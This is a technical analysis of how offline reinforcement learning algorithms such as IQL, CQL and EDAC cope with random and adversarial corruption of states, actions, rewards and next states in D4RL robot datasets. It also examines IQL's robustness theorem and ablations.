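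The damage also depends on the robot. With corrupted next states, IQL scores 1.3 on Hopper and 17.7 on Walker2d, but 36.7 on HalfCheetah, where it does worse with corrupted states (21.4). This is likely because Hopper and Walker2d can fall, which ends the episode, while HalfCheetah episodes always run to full length. If a robot can fall, two similar postures can have very different values, so a false next state can change the value target a lot.

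The decision transformer may have a different weak point, corrupted actions. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it averaged 51.1 with corrupted states, 60.9 with corrupted rewards and only 20.7 with corrupted actions. But Xu and colleagues got 52.4 with corrupted actions on the same three robots, as high as their figure for rewards. Both groups used the same noise formula for actions, so the weakness could come from how one group set up the algorithm.

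### Where each component enters training

Part of the pattern follows from where each algorithm uses each component:

| Component | BC | IQL and SQL | CQL, EDAC and MSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| State s | Policy input | Input to Q, V and policy | Input to Q and policy |
| Action a | Label that the policy copies | Input to Q; label that the policy copies | Input to Q |
| Reward r | Not used | Value target | Value target |
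| Next state s' | Not used | Value target, through V(s') | Value target, through Q at s' |

The entry points are facts about the algorithms, but the explanations below, which connect them to the scores, are mostly inference.

**Actions.** Corrupted actions affect EDAC's policy only through the Q function, because the policy isn't trained to imitate the recorded actions. IQL's policy is trained to imitate them, by minimising exp(βA) · ‖a − π(s)‖², where A is the advantage and β sets how much more weight better actions get. For a given state, this error is smallest when π(s) is the weighted average of the recorded actions. Zero-mean random noise barely changes that average if there are enough records and the weights stay about the same. BC also imitates the recorded actions, and its performance didn't drop either.

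With less data, the noise should cancel less well. Xu and colleagues trained BC on nine smaller datasets of 3,680 to 136,950 transitions each. Its average score was 26.6 with corrupted actions and 38.9 with corrupted rewards. BC doesn't use rewards, so the second score is the same as on clean data. These results are consistent with the noise cancelling less well, but dataset size isn't the only difference, because the nine tasks include robot hands and kitchen equipment.

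A single action also matters less than a single state. In Hopper, each torque lasts 0.008 seconds, and a good policy can often correct a slightly wrong torque at the next step. Q should therefore differ much less between two similar torques than between an upright posture and a toppling one. If so, crediting an outcome to the wrong action causes a smaller error than crediting it to the wrong state.

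**States.** A corrupted state goes into every network that the algorithm trains. BC uses the state only as the policy's input, and its average score fell only from 23.8 to 21.5. EDAC's policy network also receives the corrupted states, but judging by BC's small drop, that alone wouldn't reduce EDAC's score to 1. Most of the damage probably comes through the Q function.

Where an algorithm uses each component of the data doesn't fully explain how much corruption harms it. IQL and SQL use all four components in the same places, but with corrupted states IQL scores 33.5 and SQL scores 3.3.

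**Rewards and next states.** Rewards and next states affect training only through the value target. A false next state can change that target far more than a false reward can, as in the earlier Hopper example. Random reward corruption changes the target by about 15 points on average, which is the same change that results from misjudging a next state worth 300 by 5%. On Hopper, Yang and colleagues found that false next states gave the targets a heavy-tailed distribution, while false rewards hardly changed the distribution.

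*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) reports that offline algorithms can learn good policies on many benchmark datasets even when every reward is zero or has the wrong sign.

### Larger and better datasets

On medium-expert data, corrupted states are the worst case for all five algorithms that learn values. These are again averages over the three robots, from Yang and colleagues' scores at the same corruption rate and scale:

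| Algorithm | States | Actions | Rewards | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 70.2 | 67.0 | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| EDAC | −1.2 | 39.1 | 29.2 | 10.4 |
| MSG | −1.4 | 18.5 | 10.7 | 2.7 |
| CQL | 21.5 | 86.7 | 94.1 | 54.2 |
| SQL | 16.4 | 86.2 | 96.1 | 82.5 |
| IQL | 55.1 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 83.5 |

IQL scores only about 10 points lower here with corrupted next states than with corrupted actions or rewards, whereas the gap was more than 40 points on medium-replay data. So the evidence that IQL is especially vulnerable to corrupted next states comes from medium-replay data, and mainly from two robots.

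Dataset size may explain part of the change. The medium-expert sets have about two million transitions, while the medium-replay sets have between 202,000 and 402,000. In ordinary regression, random noise in the target averages out as the data grow, but noise in the input causes a bias that more data doesn't remove. If a straight line relates one state variable to value, and 30% of the readings have noise of up to one standard deviation, the noise adds 10% to the variance of the readings and makes the fitted slope about 9% too shallow. A value function that drops steeply near a fall could be distorted more than a straight line. Next-state noise acts partly as target noise, so more data should reduce some of its effect, but V can also be systematically wrong at postures it has never seen.

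The two kinds of dataset also differ in the quality of the behaviour they record, and no experiment here varies size alone, so the explanation is a guess.

### Are the noise sizes comparable?

Only the reward noise has a fixed range in points, ±30 at ε = 1, and Yang and colleagues chose that range partly for its effect. The scores under reward corruption therefore partly reflect their choice. Corrupting rewards would probably look harmless with a range of ±3 and might look more damaging than corrupting any other component with a range of ±300.

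The AntMaze results show that the harm from corrupting rewards depends heavily on the size of the true rewards. True rewards there are only 0 or 1, but the researchers kept the ±30 range for corrupted rewards while reducing the noise in states and next states. Over the four mazes, IQL averaged 4.8 with corrupted states, 5.6 with corrupted rewards, 18.1 with corrupted next states and 49.0 with corrupted actions. Corrupting rewards hurt IQL almost as much as corrupting states in the mazes, though it was one of the least harmful corruptions for IQL on the three robots above.

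Even state and action corruption aren't directly comparable, although both are measured in standard deviations. The noise is independent in each dimension, and Hopper has 11 state dimensions but only three action dimensions (torques). At ε = 1, a corrupted state is typically about 1.9 standard deviations from the true one in total distance, and a corrupted action about 1.0.

Doubling the noise scale can also reverse which type of corruption does more damage. Averaged over Walker2d and Hopper, CQL scores 31.1 with corrupted states and 66.3 with corrupted actions at ε = 1, but 20.9 and 17.3 at ε = 2. The ranking of algorithms can change too. With corrupted actions on Hopper, EDAC scores higher than IQL at ε = 1 (100.8 against 76.3) but much lower at ε = 2 (31.9 against 75.1).

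The fairest comparison is between states and next states, because they have the same number of dimensions, the same noise formula and almost the same standard deviations. On medium-replay data, corrupting next states does more harm to IQL and CQL, corrupting states does more harm to SQL and MSG, and the two harm EDAC about equally. Which part is more damaging therefore depends on the algorithm, regardless of any doubts about the reward noise.

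### What would a fair unit be?

One candidate is the error that a corruption introduces into the value estimate, in points of return. Temporal-difference learning tries to bring this quantity to zero on average:

δ = r + γV(s') − Q(s, a)

Suppose researchers first learn good Q and V functions from the clean data. They can then calculate how far each alteration moves δ:

- reward: r̂ − r
- next state: γ[V(ŝ') − V(s')]
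- state: Q(s, a) − Q(ŝ, a)
- action: Q(s, a) − Q(s, â)

All four are in the same unit, so researchers could adjust each noise range until the average absolute change was, say, 15 points, and then compare scores. For Hopper, that would mean keeping the current reward noise and probably using much less noise for next states.

In the theoretical paper *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) study an adversary who alters rewards and next states during data collection. They measure corruption by how far it shifts the expected value target, summed over all records, and call it "hard and unnecessary" to describe each individual alteration.

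Yang and colleagues extend the idea to all four components in their analysis of IQL. For rewards and next states, they use the change in the value target. For states and actions, they use the logarithm of the factor by which corruption changes the probability of an action in a given state. Adding the two makes sense for IQL because its weights, exp(βA), convert differences in value into changes in log-probability. The total is an upper limit on how far corruption can shift the policy that IQL tries to imitate. It would be of little use for judging EDAC, an ensemble method that doesn't imitate the logged data.

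Their definition isn't ready for use in experiments either, because it takes the largest change over every possible value function. Some value function assigns very different values to two postures a millimetre apart, so in a deterministic simulator, a tiny nudge to s' would count as much as replacing it completely. An experimenter would need to fix one value function, as in the calculation above.

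One weakness of that calculation is that a Q function learned from clean data has to extrapolate at postures no robot has been in. The average absolute change also doesn't show whether the errors cancel, and it leaves out the damage from copying a false action, which is the only way action corruption affects BC.

Another option is the ε-contamination model, which measures corruption only by the share of records altered. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to linear problems, in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on d features. They prove that an attacker who rewrites a share ε of the records can cause a performance loss proportional to dε, even by changing only the rewards. Corrupted rewards seem to do fairly little damage in most of the robot experiments because the noise has a limited range and averages zero, but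 a real attacker need not meet either condition.

For someone with a real log, it is probably most useful to measure corruption relative to the errors that their own equipment or staff make. One standard deviation of Hopper's torso height is 18 centimetres, and only a very bad height sensor would make errors that large. A comparison based on realistic faults could produce yet another ranking of which corruption is most damaging.

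### When next states stop being the main problem

Robust IQL, Yang and colleagues' modified version of IQL, limits the influence of extreme value targets, among other changes. TRACER, by Yang, Wang and colleagues, builds on it by learning a distribution of values and giving less weight to records with uncertain ones. The table gives their averages in the same medium-replay tests:

| Algorithm | States | Actions | Rewards | Next states |
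|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 33.5 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 |
| Robust IQL | 39.4 | 72.7 | 70.5 | 57.6 |
| TRACER | 43.2 | 74.1 | 70.4 | 56.5 |

Robust IQL gains 39 points with corrupted next states but only 6 with corrupted states. Corrupted states therefore become its hardest case, even though Yang and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each robot and component. It also does worst with corrupted states in AntMaze, despite the reduced state noise, averaging 20.7 compared with at least 33 for any other corrupted component. In Hopper, however, both robust methods still score lower with corrupted next states than with corrupted states.

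Yang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to an additional distribution shift. When 30% of the states are altered, the policy trains partly on postures that the robot never takes, but at test time it sees only real ones. This explanation is plausible and fits the way Robust IQL works, since limiting extreme targets can't correct a false input. Xu and colleagues give the same reason why their robust decision transformer performs worse when many states are false, but neither group tests the explanation directly.

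State corruption is even harder to handle when the data is stored as trajectories. In Xu and colleagues' tests on the full datasets, Robust IQL averaged 22.7 with corrupted states, 57.8 with corrupted actions and 60.4 with corrupted rewards. They point out that temporal-difference methods depend on the next state, so one false reading corrupts both an input and a target. Their shorter training may account for some of the drop from 39.4 to 22.7, but it doesn't easily explain why the scores for actions and rewards stayed so much higher. A faulty sensor normally produces this double error, so state readings are probably the first thing to check in a real log.

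## Is adversarial corruption worse than random corruption?

Adversarial corruption is worse on average, but most of the extra harm comes from false actions, and most of the rest comes from false next states. Yang and colleagues report that every algorithm loses more performance under adversarial corruption than under random corruption. This is true of the overall averages (IQL, for example, scores 43.6 under random corruption and 33.1 under adversarial corruption), but it does not always hold for individual components. Each cell below gives the score under random corruption, then under adversarial corruption, averaged over the three robots (medium-replay data, c = 0.3, ε = 1).

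| Algorithm | States | Actions | Rewards | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 21.5 → 22.9 | 25.7 → 11.6 | 23.8 → 23.8 | 23.8 → 23.8 |
| EDAC | 1.0 → 12.4 | 77.1 → 33.4 | 15.2 → 39.6 | 0.7 → 1.2 |
| MSG | 2.1 → 6.7 | 38.3 → 21.9 | 20.3 → 26.6 | 7.2 → −0.3 |
| CQL | 23.7 → 48.3 | 50.8 → 19.0 | 57.6 → 38.3 | 9.9 → 1.0 |
| SQL | 3.3 → 6.1 | 64.1 → 31.3 | 42.6 → 59.6 | 25.0 → 10.7 |
| IQL | 33.5 → 34.4 | 63.3 → 31.0 | 59.1 → 57.8 | 18.6 → 9.3 |
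| Robust IQL | 39.4 → 52.2 | 72.7 → 53.8 | 70.5 → 65.0 | 57.6 → 54.0 |

Corrupted actions account for about three-quarters of the drop in IQL's score, and corrupted next states account for nearly all the rest. When states are corrupted, each of the seven algorithms has a higher average score under the adversarial attack than under random noise.

### Actions and next states

The attack on actions lowers the score in all 21 combinations of algorithm and robot, probably because its errors don't cancel out the way random noise largely does. The attack moves each action it corrupts in a direction that lowers the pretrained Q function's value, and that direction is probably similar in similar states. If 30% of the records near some posture have one torque shifted by one standard deviation in the same direction, the average recorded torque shifts by 0.3 standard deviations, and more data doesn't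 reduce the error. BC copies that average, and its score falls by more than half. Algorithms that learn values also credit the bad action with the good outcome recorded with it.

The attack on next states makes value targets too low, whereas random noise can make them too high or too low. Most of the extra harm appears on HalfCheetah, where SQL falls from 35.5 with random noise to 10.4 under attack, and CQL from 29.2 to −1.6. On Walker2d and Hopper, EDAC, CQL and IQL already score below 20 with random noise, so their scores can't fall much further.

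### Why is the attack on states milder?

With corrupted states, scores rise under the attack in 17 of the 21 combinations, and CQL's average doubles. TRACER, the method by Yang, Wang and colleagues, also scores higher under the attack, 57.1 instead of 43.2. The gains for IQL and BC are too small to mean much, at about one point each, and EDAC's gain comes entirely from Hopper, where its four runs varied widely (36.2 ± 16.2).

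Xu and colleagues found the same pattern on smaller datasets that included robot hands and kitchen tasks. Seven of their eight methods, including the decision transformer, scored higher on average with adversarial states than with random ones. The attack on actions was again much more harmful for most methods, and cut BC's average from 26.6 to 6.3.

These results show that the attack on states does not find the most harmful alterations. Random noise and the attack have the same limit, one standard deviation per dimension at ε = 1, so every random alteration was also available to the attack. An attack that found the most harmful alterations would do at least as much damage as random noise.

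The attack may do less harm than random noise because of where it moves the false states. It looks for false states ŝ with low Q_p(ŝ, a), which are postures where action a works badly, such as the start of a fall. A good policy rarely visits these postures, so errors there may do little harm at test time. Random noise moves states in every direction, so more of the false ones may land among the healthy postures the policy usually visits. The attack may also make smaller changes overall. Its search barely moves dimensions that have little effect on Q_p, so those dimensions stay almost accurate if the search starts near the true state. Neither group tests these explanations.

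### Why are sign flips often milder than random rewards?

At ε = 1, the adversarial attack on rewards only reverses the sign of each reward selected for corruption. In 11 of the 18 combinations of robot and value-learning algorithm, this does less harm than replacing rewards with random draws between −30 and 30. The main exception is CQL, which scores 32.6 on HalfCheetah under random corruption and −1.7 under the adversarial attack.

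The size of the errors probably explains much of the difference. On average, the recorded reward is 0.4 times the true reward with sign flips and 0.7 times with random draws, but sign flips add much less noise. If the true reward is always 2.37, the recorded rewards have a standard deviation of only 2.2 with sign flips, against 9.5 with random draws. Relative to the noise, sign flips preserve about two and a half times as much of the true reward as random draws do.

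Li offers another reason why false rewards can be harmless. Pessimism encourages an algorithm to stay close to the data, and on some datasets that is enough to produce a good policy. However, this can't be the main reason on Walker2d's medium-replay data. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reversed every reward in that dataset, and IQL's score fell from 80.2 to −0.2. When they reversed only 30%, it scored 78.7. IQL therefore depended on the rewards, but the 70% left unchanged were enough for it to score almost as well as before.

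Xu, Gumaste and Singh also designed a reward attack aimed at the final policy. The attacker trains several good policies and one bad policy, which learns from reversed rewards. It then raises the rewards for actions that resemble the bad policy's and lowers them for actions that resemble the good policies'. The researchers limited both the largest change and the total change to what flipping the signs of 30% of the rewards would need, though the attack could alter a different share of the records. IQL's score on Walker2d fell to 31.9 under this attack. But the attack wasn't always stronger than the sign flips, since CQL on Hopper scored 30.3 under the attack and 25.1 under the flips.

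When all four components are corrupted at once, which type of corruption is worse depends on the robot. In tests by Yang, Wang and colleagues, IQL averaged 20.8 under random corruption and 15.7 under adversarial corruption. It scored lower under adversarial corruption on HalfCheetah and Hopper, but higher on Walker2d (16.6, compared with 12.4 under random corruption).

### What would a true worst case require?

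A worst-case attacker would look for the altered dataset that produces the worst trained policy:

minimise J(π(D̂)) over all permitted datasets D̂

Here π(D̂) is the policy the algorithm learns from D̂, and J is that policy's return in the real environment. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes this as a bilevel (two-level) optimisation. The inner level trains a model on the altered data, and the outer level uses the result to choose more harmful alterations.

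The standard attack leaves out the inner level, so it takes no account of what an algorithm would learn from all the altered records together. It uses a surrogate agent, trained once on clean data, in place of the algorithm under test, and alters each chosen record separately to lower the surrogate's Q estimate. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* describes its alterations as crafted to "maximize the damage to the agent's performance", but it also relies on a pretrained agent's Q functions.

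The inner level is slow to compute because the attacker must retrain the policy after every change to the data. Yang and colleagues report that 1,000 IQL updates on Hopper take 8.7 seconds, so one run of three million updates takes more than seven hours. Retraining after each of 100 adjustments would take about a month for a single dataset and algorithm. The attacker would also have to choose adjustments for about 1.3 million numbers, since corrupting 30% of Hopper's 402,000 transitions means changing 11 state values in each.

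A gradient would show which way to move all those numbers at once, but it also takes a lot of computation. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), which studies attacks on learned models of an environment, explains that the direct method involves solving linear systems and computing Hessians, which are matrices of second derivatives. IQL's policy network for Hopper has about 70,000 weights, so its full Hessian would have nearly five billion entries.

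An attacker could do more damage than random corruption does, even without solving the two-level problem. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that it is inefficient to set the same limit on the change to every record. Its attack concentrates the changes on records with large temporal-difference errors, where they have more influence on the trained model.

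The choice of surrogate may also matter. Yang and colleagues used EDAC, while Xu and colleagues used IQL. EDAC's results don't clearly show that an attack does the most harm to the algorithm that served as its surrogate. With false actions, EDAC scores 57% lower under the attack than under random noise, compared with 43% lower for MSG and 63% lower for CQL. Neither paper changes the surrogate while keeping everything else the same.

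### What happens when the limit doubles?

Yang and colleagues repeated the tests on Walker2d and Hopper with ε = 2. The table shows IQL's average score on these two robots.

| Corrupted component | Random, ε = 1 | Random, ε = 2 | Adversarial, ε = 1 | Adversarial, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 39.6 | 48.6 | 35.3 | 45.7 |
| Actions | 73.8 | 72.5 | 32.7 | 12.4 |
| Rewards | 67.5 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 23.8 |
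| Next states | 9.5 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Doubling the random noise in actions barely changes the score, but doubling the limit on the attack cuts it by more than half. The effect is largest on Walker2d. With adversarial actions at ε = 2, IQL scores 3.0, Robust IQL scores 7.9, and no algorithm scores above 9.2. With random noise of the same scale, IQL scores 69.9 and Robust IQL scores 82.9. Robust IQL's low score at ε = 2 could not have been predicted from its 66.1 under the attack at ε = 1.

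The reward attack also becomes far more harmful at ε = 2, probably because the average recorded reward is then only a tenth of its true value.

With corrupted states, IQL's score rises when the limit on alterations doubles. A true worst-case attack could not do less damage under the larger limit, which permits every alteration the smaller one does. The score also rises under random noise, so the increase may be partly due to chance. False states that are very far from real ones may also interfere less with what the policy learns about the real ones.

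### What does a good adversarial score certify?

A good score under attack shows that an algorithm coped with the alterations from one particular search, but doesn't guarantee that it would cope with others inside the same limit. With corrupted states, for instance, CQL averages 48.3 under the attack but only 23.7 under random noise. For states, actions and next states, both kinds of corruption share a limit, so the worst-case score can be no higher than the lower of the two scores, which is therefore the better guide. A low score is stronger evidence than a good one because it demonstrates that a permitted dataset can ruin the policy.

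*COPA* (2022) certifies how many poisoned trajectories a policy can tolerate before a specified guarantee no longer holds, rather than testing the policy against one attack.

A real attacker may be weaker than the standard attack in some ways and stronger in others. The standard attack needs a surrogate trained on all the clean data, while *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a malicious data provider who can access only part of the dataset. But the provider aims to minimise the trained policy's total reward, which the standard attack does not measure.

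## Why does implicit Q-learning tolerate corrupted data?

IQL's policy learns by imitating recorded actions. Inaccurate value estimates can change how much weight it gives each of those actions, but they can't easily push it towards actions outside the dataset. Yang and colleagues consider this the main reason for IQL's robustness and support it with a theorem and an ablation (an experiment that removes one part of an algorithm at a time). Both have gaps, and other results suggest that imitation is only part of the explanation.

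### The three losses

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, introduced IQL. It trains three kinds of network, each with its own loss averaged over the recorded transitions:

- Q function: minimise (r + γV(s') − Q(s, a))²
- value function: minimise |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)
- policy: maximise exp(βA) · log π(a|s), where A = Q(s, a) − V(s)

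The Q loss is an ordinary squared error, which pulls Q(s, a) towards the mean of its value targets. If there are many similar records, random errors in their rewards and next states partly cancel out.

**The V loss** is expectile regression. The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.7, the setting in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the loss weights squared errors by 0.7 for actions better than V(s) and by 0.3 for worse ones. V(s) therefore ends up somewhat above the average value of the recorded actions. At τ = 0.5 it would equal the average, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the value of the best recorded action.

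Expectile regression also limits the overestimation caused by picking the highest of several noisy estimates. In the earlier example of ten actions all worth 300, the highest estimate averaged about 331. With τ = 0.7 and many such estimates, V would be about 307.

IQL learns a separate value function V instead of applying the expectile directly to the value targets. Kostrikov and colleagues rejected the direct approach because a high target may come from a lucky next state rather than a good action, and the expectile would favour both. It would also favour a record that looks good only because someone altered its reward or next state. IQL's squared Q loss averages over such records before the expectile favours the better actions.

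The policy loss is a weighted imitation loss, and β controls how strongly the weights favour better actions. At β = 0 every action has the same weight, so the loss reduces to behaviour cloning. Yang and colleagues use β = 3.

IQL trains Q and V without using the policy. This avoids a feedback loop in actor-critic methods, where the policy can drift towards actions with overestimated values, which then enter the next round of targets.

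### How the weights work

Suppose a log contains three actions that differ only in the torque at one hinge, all taken from nearly the same Hopper posture. The values below are invented. With τ = 0.7, V is 300.31.

| Recorded torque | Q | Advantage A | Weight exp(3A) | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 299 | −1.31 | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 300 | −0.31 | 0.40 | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 301 | 0.69 | 7.98 | 95.0% |

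A policy that outputs a single action does best with the weighted average of the three torques, 0.48. Behaviour cloning would output the unweighted average, 0.07.

Suppose corruption adds 15 points to the reward recorded with the worst action, and the Q function learns this error in full. The action's Q value rises to 314, V rises to 307.8 and the action's advantage becomes 6.2, so the formula gives it a weight of about 130 million. Kostrikov and colleagues cap weights at 100, but the policy still outputs −0.4 because the other two weights are now so close to zero.

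The exponential weights can turn one false reward into a bad decision. The Q network would usually smooth away some of the error, because it also fits neighbouring records. Even without that smoothing, the policy outputs a torque that the robot used in that posture. A policy that maximized the Q function could choose a torque as extreme as −1 or 1, where the log may have no records to correct the Q function's error.

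### What happens without imitation?

Yang and colleagues tested which part of IQL matters by training four versions on Hopper and Walker2d. They corrupted all four components, each at a rate of 0.1 and a scale of 1:

1. Standard IQL, with τ = 0.7.
2. IQL with τ = 0.5, so V estimates the average recorded action.
3. IQL without expectile regression. The target for Q becomes r + γQ(s', π(s')), which uses the policy's own action, but the policy still learns by weighted imitation.
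4. IQL with the usual Q and V losses, but a policy that simply maximises Q(s, π(s)).

Standard IQL did better than both versions with altered value learning. The version that trained its policy to maximise the Q function scored close to zero, well below behaviour cloning. Yang and colleagues conclude that expectile regression helps, but that the supervised policy step is the key to robustness.

Standard IQL and the Q-climbing version learn Q and V in the same way because the policy never influences either function. They differ only in how they turn those values into a policy, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of that step.

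But the ablation has no clean-data control. Nothing keeps the Q-climbing version near recorded actions, which are the only ones where IQL's losses train Q. It might fail on clean data too, for the same reasons as offline SAC. If so, its collapse is weak evidence about the effects of corruption.

The Q-climbing version also differs from IQL in two ways: it follows Q and has no imitation term. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) separates these differences on clean data. It compares weighted imitation with a policy that maximises Q plus an imitation term, which penalises actions unlike the recorded ones, using the same learned values for both. The policy that maximises Q plus the imitation term matched or outperformed weighted imitation in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value-learning method.

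With IQL's values, the combined policy scored 81 on Walker2d and weighted imitation scored 73. On Hopper, they scored 52 and 53. The gap was much larger on a walking task with data from exploratory policies, where the combined policy scored 191 and weighted imitation scored 99. Park and colleagues tuned each policy method separately for each setting, so a poor choice of β is unlikely to explain the gap.

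So a policy trained to maximize Q can work well if something keeps it near the data. Yang and colleagues' ablation doesn't include the combined policy. Testing it on corrupted data would show whether IQL's robustness requires weighted imitation or just some constraint that keeps the policy close to recorded actions.

Park and colleagues recommend against weighted imitation because it makes too little use of the value function. The trained policy's actions stay within the range spanned by the recorded ones, and more data for training the policy generally helps more than better values do. This weakness may become an advantage when the data is corrupted, because errors in the values affect the policy less.

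### The theorem

Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much return IQL can lose to corruption. In slightly simplified notation:

J_clean − J_corrupt ≤ √(2M) · R / (1 − γ)² · (√e₁ + √e₂) + 2R / (1 − γ)² · √(Mζ / N)

J_clean and J_corrupt are the expected discounted returns of the policies that IQL learns from clean and corrupted data. The other symbols are as follows:

- R is the largest possible reward, and N is the number of records.
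- e₁ and e₂ are imitation errors on clean and corrupted data. They measure how far the learned policy is from the one IQL tries to imitate, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
- M measures coverage. It is large if the policies that IQL tries to imitate often visit states and actions that are rare in the data.
- ζ is the total corruption, by the measure described earlier. Each record adds twice its change in value target, plus its change in log-probability.

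The policy that IQL tries to imitate is the one that collected the data, reweighted by exp(βA). The theorem sets β = 1, though Yang and colleagues say that the proof extends to any constant. It has four steps:

1. **Split the loss into three gaps.** One is between the policy learned from clean data and the policy it imitates. Another is between the clean and corrupted versions of the imitated policy. The last is between the corrupted version and the policy learned from it.
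2. **Turn returns into probabilities.** A standard result, the performance difference lemma, limits each gap in return to R / (1 − γ)² times the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities.
3. **Turn probabilities into KL divergence.** Pinsker's inequality limits a difference in probabilities to the square root of twice the KL divergence. The coverage assumption then replaces the states a policy visits with the states in the data, at the cost of a factor M inside the root. This gives the two imitation terms.
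4. **Measure the effect of corruption on the imitated policy.** In each recorded state, corruption can multiply the probability of an action by a limited factor, which depends exponentially on the change in the value target. Taking the logarithm removes the exponential, and averaging over the N records gives the term in √(Mζ / N).

The logarithm makes the bound much less sensitive to changes in action probabilities than to changes in value targets. Corruption that changes an action's probability by a factor of 1,000 adds about 7 to ζ, while corruption that changes a value target by 1,000 points adds 2,000.

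### Does the theorem apply to the experiments?

The proof assumes that IQL has already learned the optimal value function. Under this assumption, a corrupted next state can distort only the target computed from its own record, so the proof leaves out much of the damage that corruption can do. In real training, the error also enters the learned value function and spreads to earlier steps.

Kostrikov and colleagues proved that IQL's values approach those of the best policy the data support. But their result requires clean data and holds only as τ approaches 1, while the experiments use τ = 0.7. Yang and colleagues' argument for the corrupted case assumes unlimited data. It also replaces IQL's squared Q loss with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of extreme errors and is used in their modified algorithm, Robust IQL.

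Another condition is that the amount of corruption, ζ, must grow more slowly than the dataset size, N, for the last term to shrink to zero. This would happen if, for example, the number of altered records grew with the square root of N. Hopper's dataset of 402,000 transitions would then have about 630 altered records, whereas the main experiments alter 30%, or about 120,000. At a fixed rate of corruption, doubling the data also doubles ζ, so the bound stays the same.

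The bound also stays very high. If rewards are never negative, the expected discounted returns of two policies can differ by at most R / (1 − γ). The corruption term is smaller than that only if Mζ / N is below ((1 − γ) / 2)², which is 0.000025 for γ = 0.99. Random reward corruption changes about 30% of Hopper's rewards by 15 points on average, so ζ / N is about 2 × 0.3 × 15 = 9, and Mζ / N is at least that large because M is at least 1. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out IQL losing all of its return in these experiments.

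Yang and colleagues compare their result with the earlier theory by Zhang and colleagues, in which the loss grows with the square root of the share of altered records. The two results match if each altered record adds at most 1 to ζ, but a reward error of 15 points adds 30.

The probability ratios cause a more basic problem. Yang and colleagues define the dataset's action probabilities by counting how often each action occurs in each state. With continuous readings, an exact state will usually occur only once, so its one recorded action has probability 1 and every other action has probability 0. Dividing the true probability of those other actions by 0 gives an infinite ratio, which makes ζ infinite even if nobody has altered the data.

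The KL divergence is also infinite for a policy that outputs a single action, as the policies in the main experiments do. A version of the theorem for robots could replace counts with smooth probability densities and treat the policy's output as the centre of a normal distribution. The published theorem is better suited to problems with few states and actions, all of which occur many times in the log.

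The theorem explains why imitation can limit the effect of errors in individual records once the values are right, but not why IQL learns usable values from a log with 30% false records.

### Is weighted imitation enough?

Sparse Q-learning (SQL) uses the same kind of policy step as IQL, yet with randomly corrupted states it scores far below behaviour cloning on both medium-replay and medium-expert data. This is strong evidence that the policy step alone doesn't explain IQL's tolerance of corrupted data.

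If corruption only made the weights uninformative, weighted imitation should perform about as well as behaviour cloning. SQL performs worse than that, so its weights probably make its policy worse. IQL also falls below behaviour cloning in some settings, such as Hopper with corrupted next states.

Weights can do harm by concentrating on too few records. Park and colleagues note, for example, that a transition with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e². In their tests on a small, clean maze dataset, strong weighting caused severe overfitting. Corruption could make this worse if false values produce the largest weights.

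SQL's collapse is surprising because *Offline RL with No OOD Actions* (2023), which introduced SQL, reports that it is more robust than IQL on noisy data. The paper attributes this to sparsity in how SQL learns its value function, which means that some records have no influence on the result. This helps if those records are the corrupted ones. When states are corrupted, SQL may ignore good records instead, but Yang and colleagues do not investigate why it fails.

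Imitation may not be necessary for tolerating corrupted data. CQL's policy doesn't copy recorded actions, yet it nearly matched IQL under mixed corruption at the rate used in the ablation. CQL's pessimism keeps it close to the data instead, while the Q-climbing version of IQL had neither imitation nor pessimism. EDAC doesn't imitate either, and it outscored IQL when only the actions were randomly corrupted.

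Better value learning can also make IQL more robust without changing the policy loss. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* changes only how IQL's V network updates its weights. At each update, the method moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss. It then calculates the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. This favours solutions where small changes in the weights make little difference to the loss.

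The paper tests the method on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, corrupting either the states alone or the states, actions and rewards together. IQL's average score rose from 34.5 to 44.4 under random corruption and from 22.5 to 36.0 under adversarial corruption. The size of the gain is uncertain, since each result averages only three runs and the paper varies the length of the first step by robot and type of corruption. On Hopper, with adversarial corruption of all three components, the score rose from 16.3 to 55.3, but with a standard deviation of 27.9.

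In a further test with Robust IQL on HalfCheetah, applying the method to V raised the average score from 26.0 to 29.0. Applying it to the policy or the Q functions alone lowered the score. So even if imitation protects IQL from the collapse seen in the ablation, errors in V still seem to lower its score by many points.

### The cost of copying bad actions

Hu (2025) argues in *CAWR* that weighted imitation is itself too sensitive to bad data. Hu uses "corruption" to mean poor actions that are logged with their true rewards and next states. The experiments use unaltered D4RL datasets.

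Hu identifies two problems. The first is that the policy IQL is trained to imitate depends on how often each action occurs in the log, so a good action can be too rare for its higher weight to compensate. Suppose a good action accounts for 1% of the records for some posture and a poor one accounts for 99%. If the good action's advantage is 1 point higher and β = 3, its weight is 20 times as large, but the imitated policy would still choose the poor action 83% of the time.

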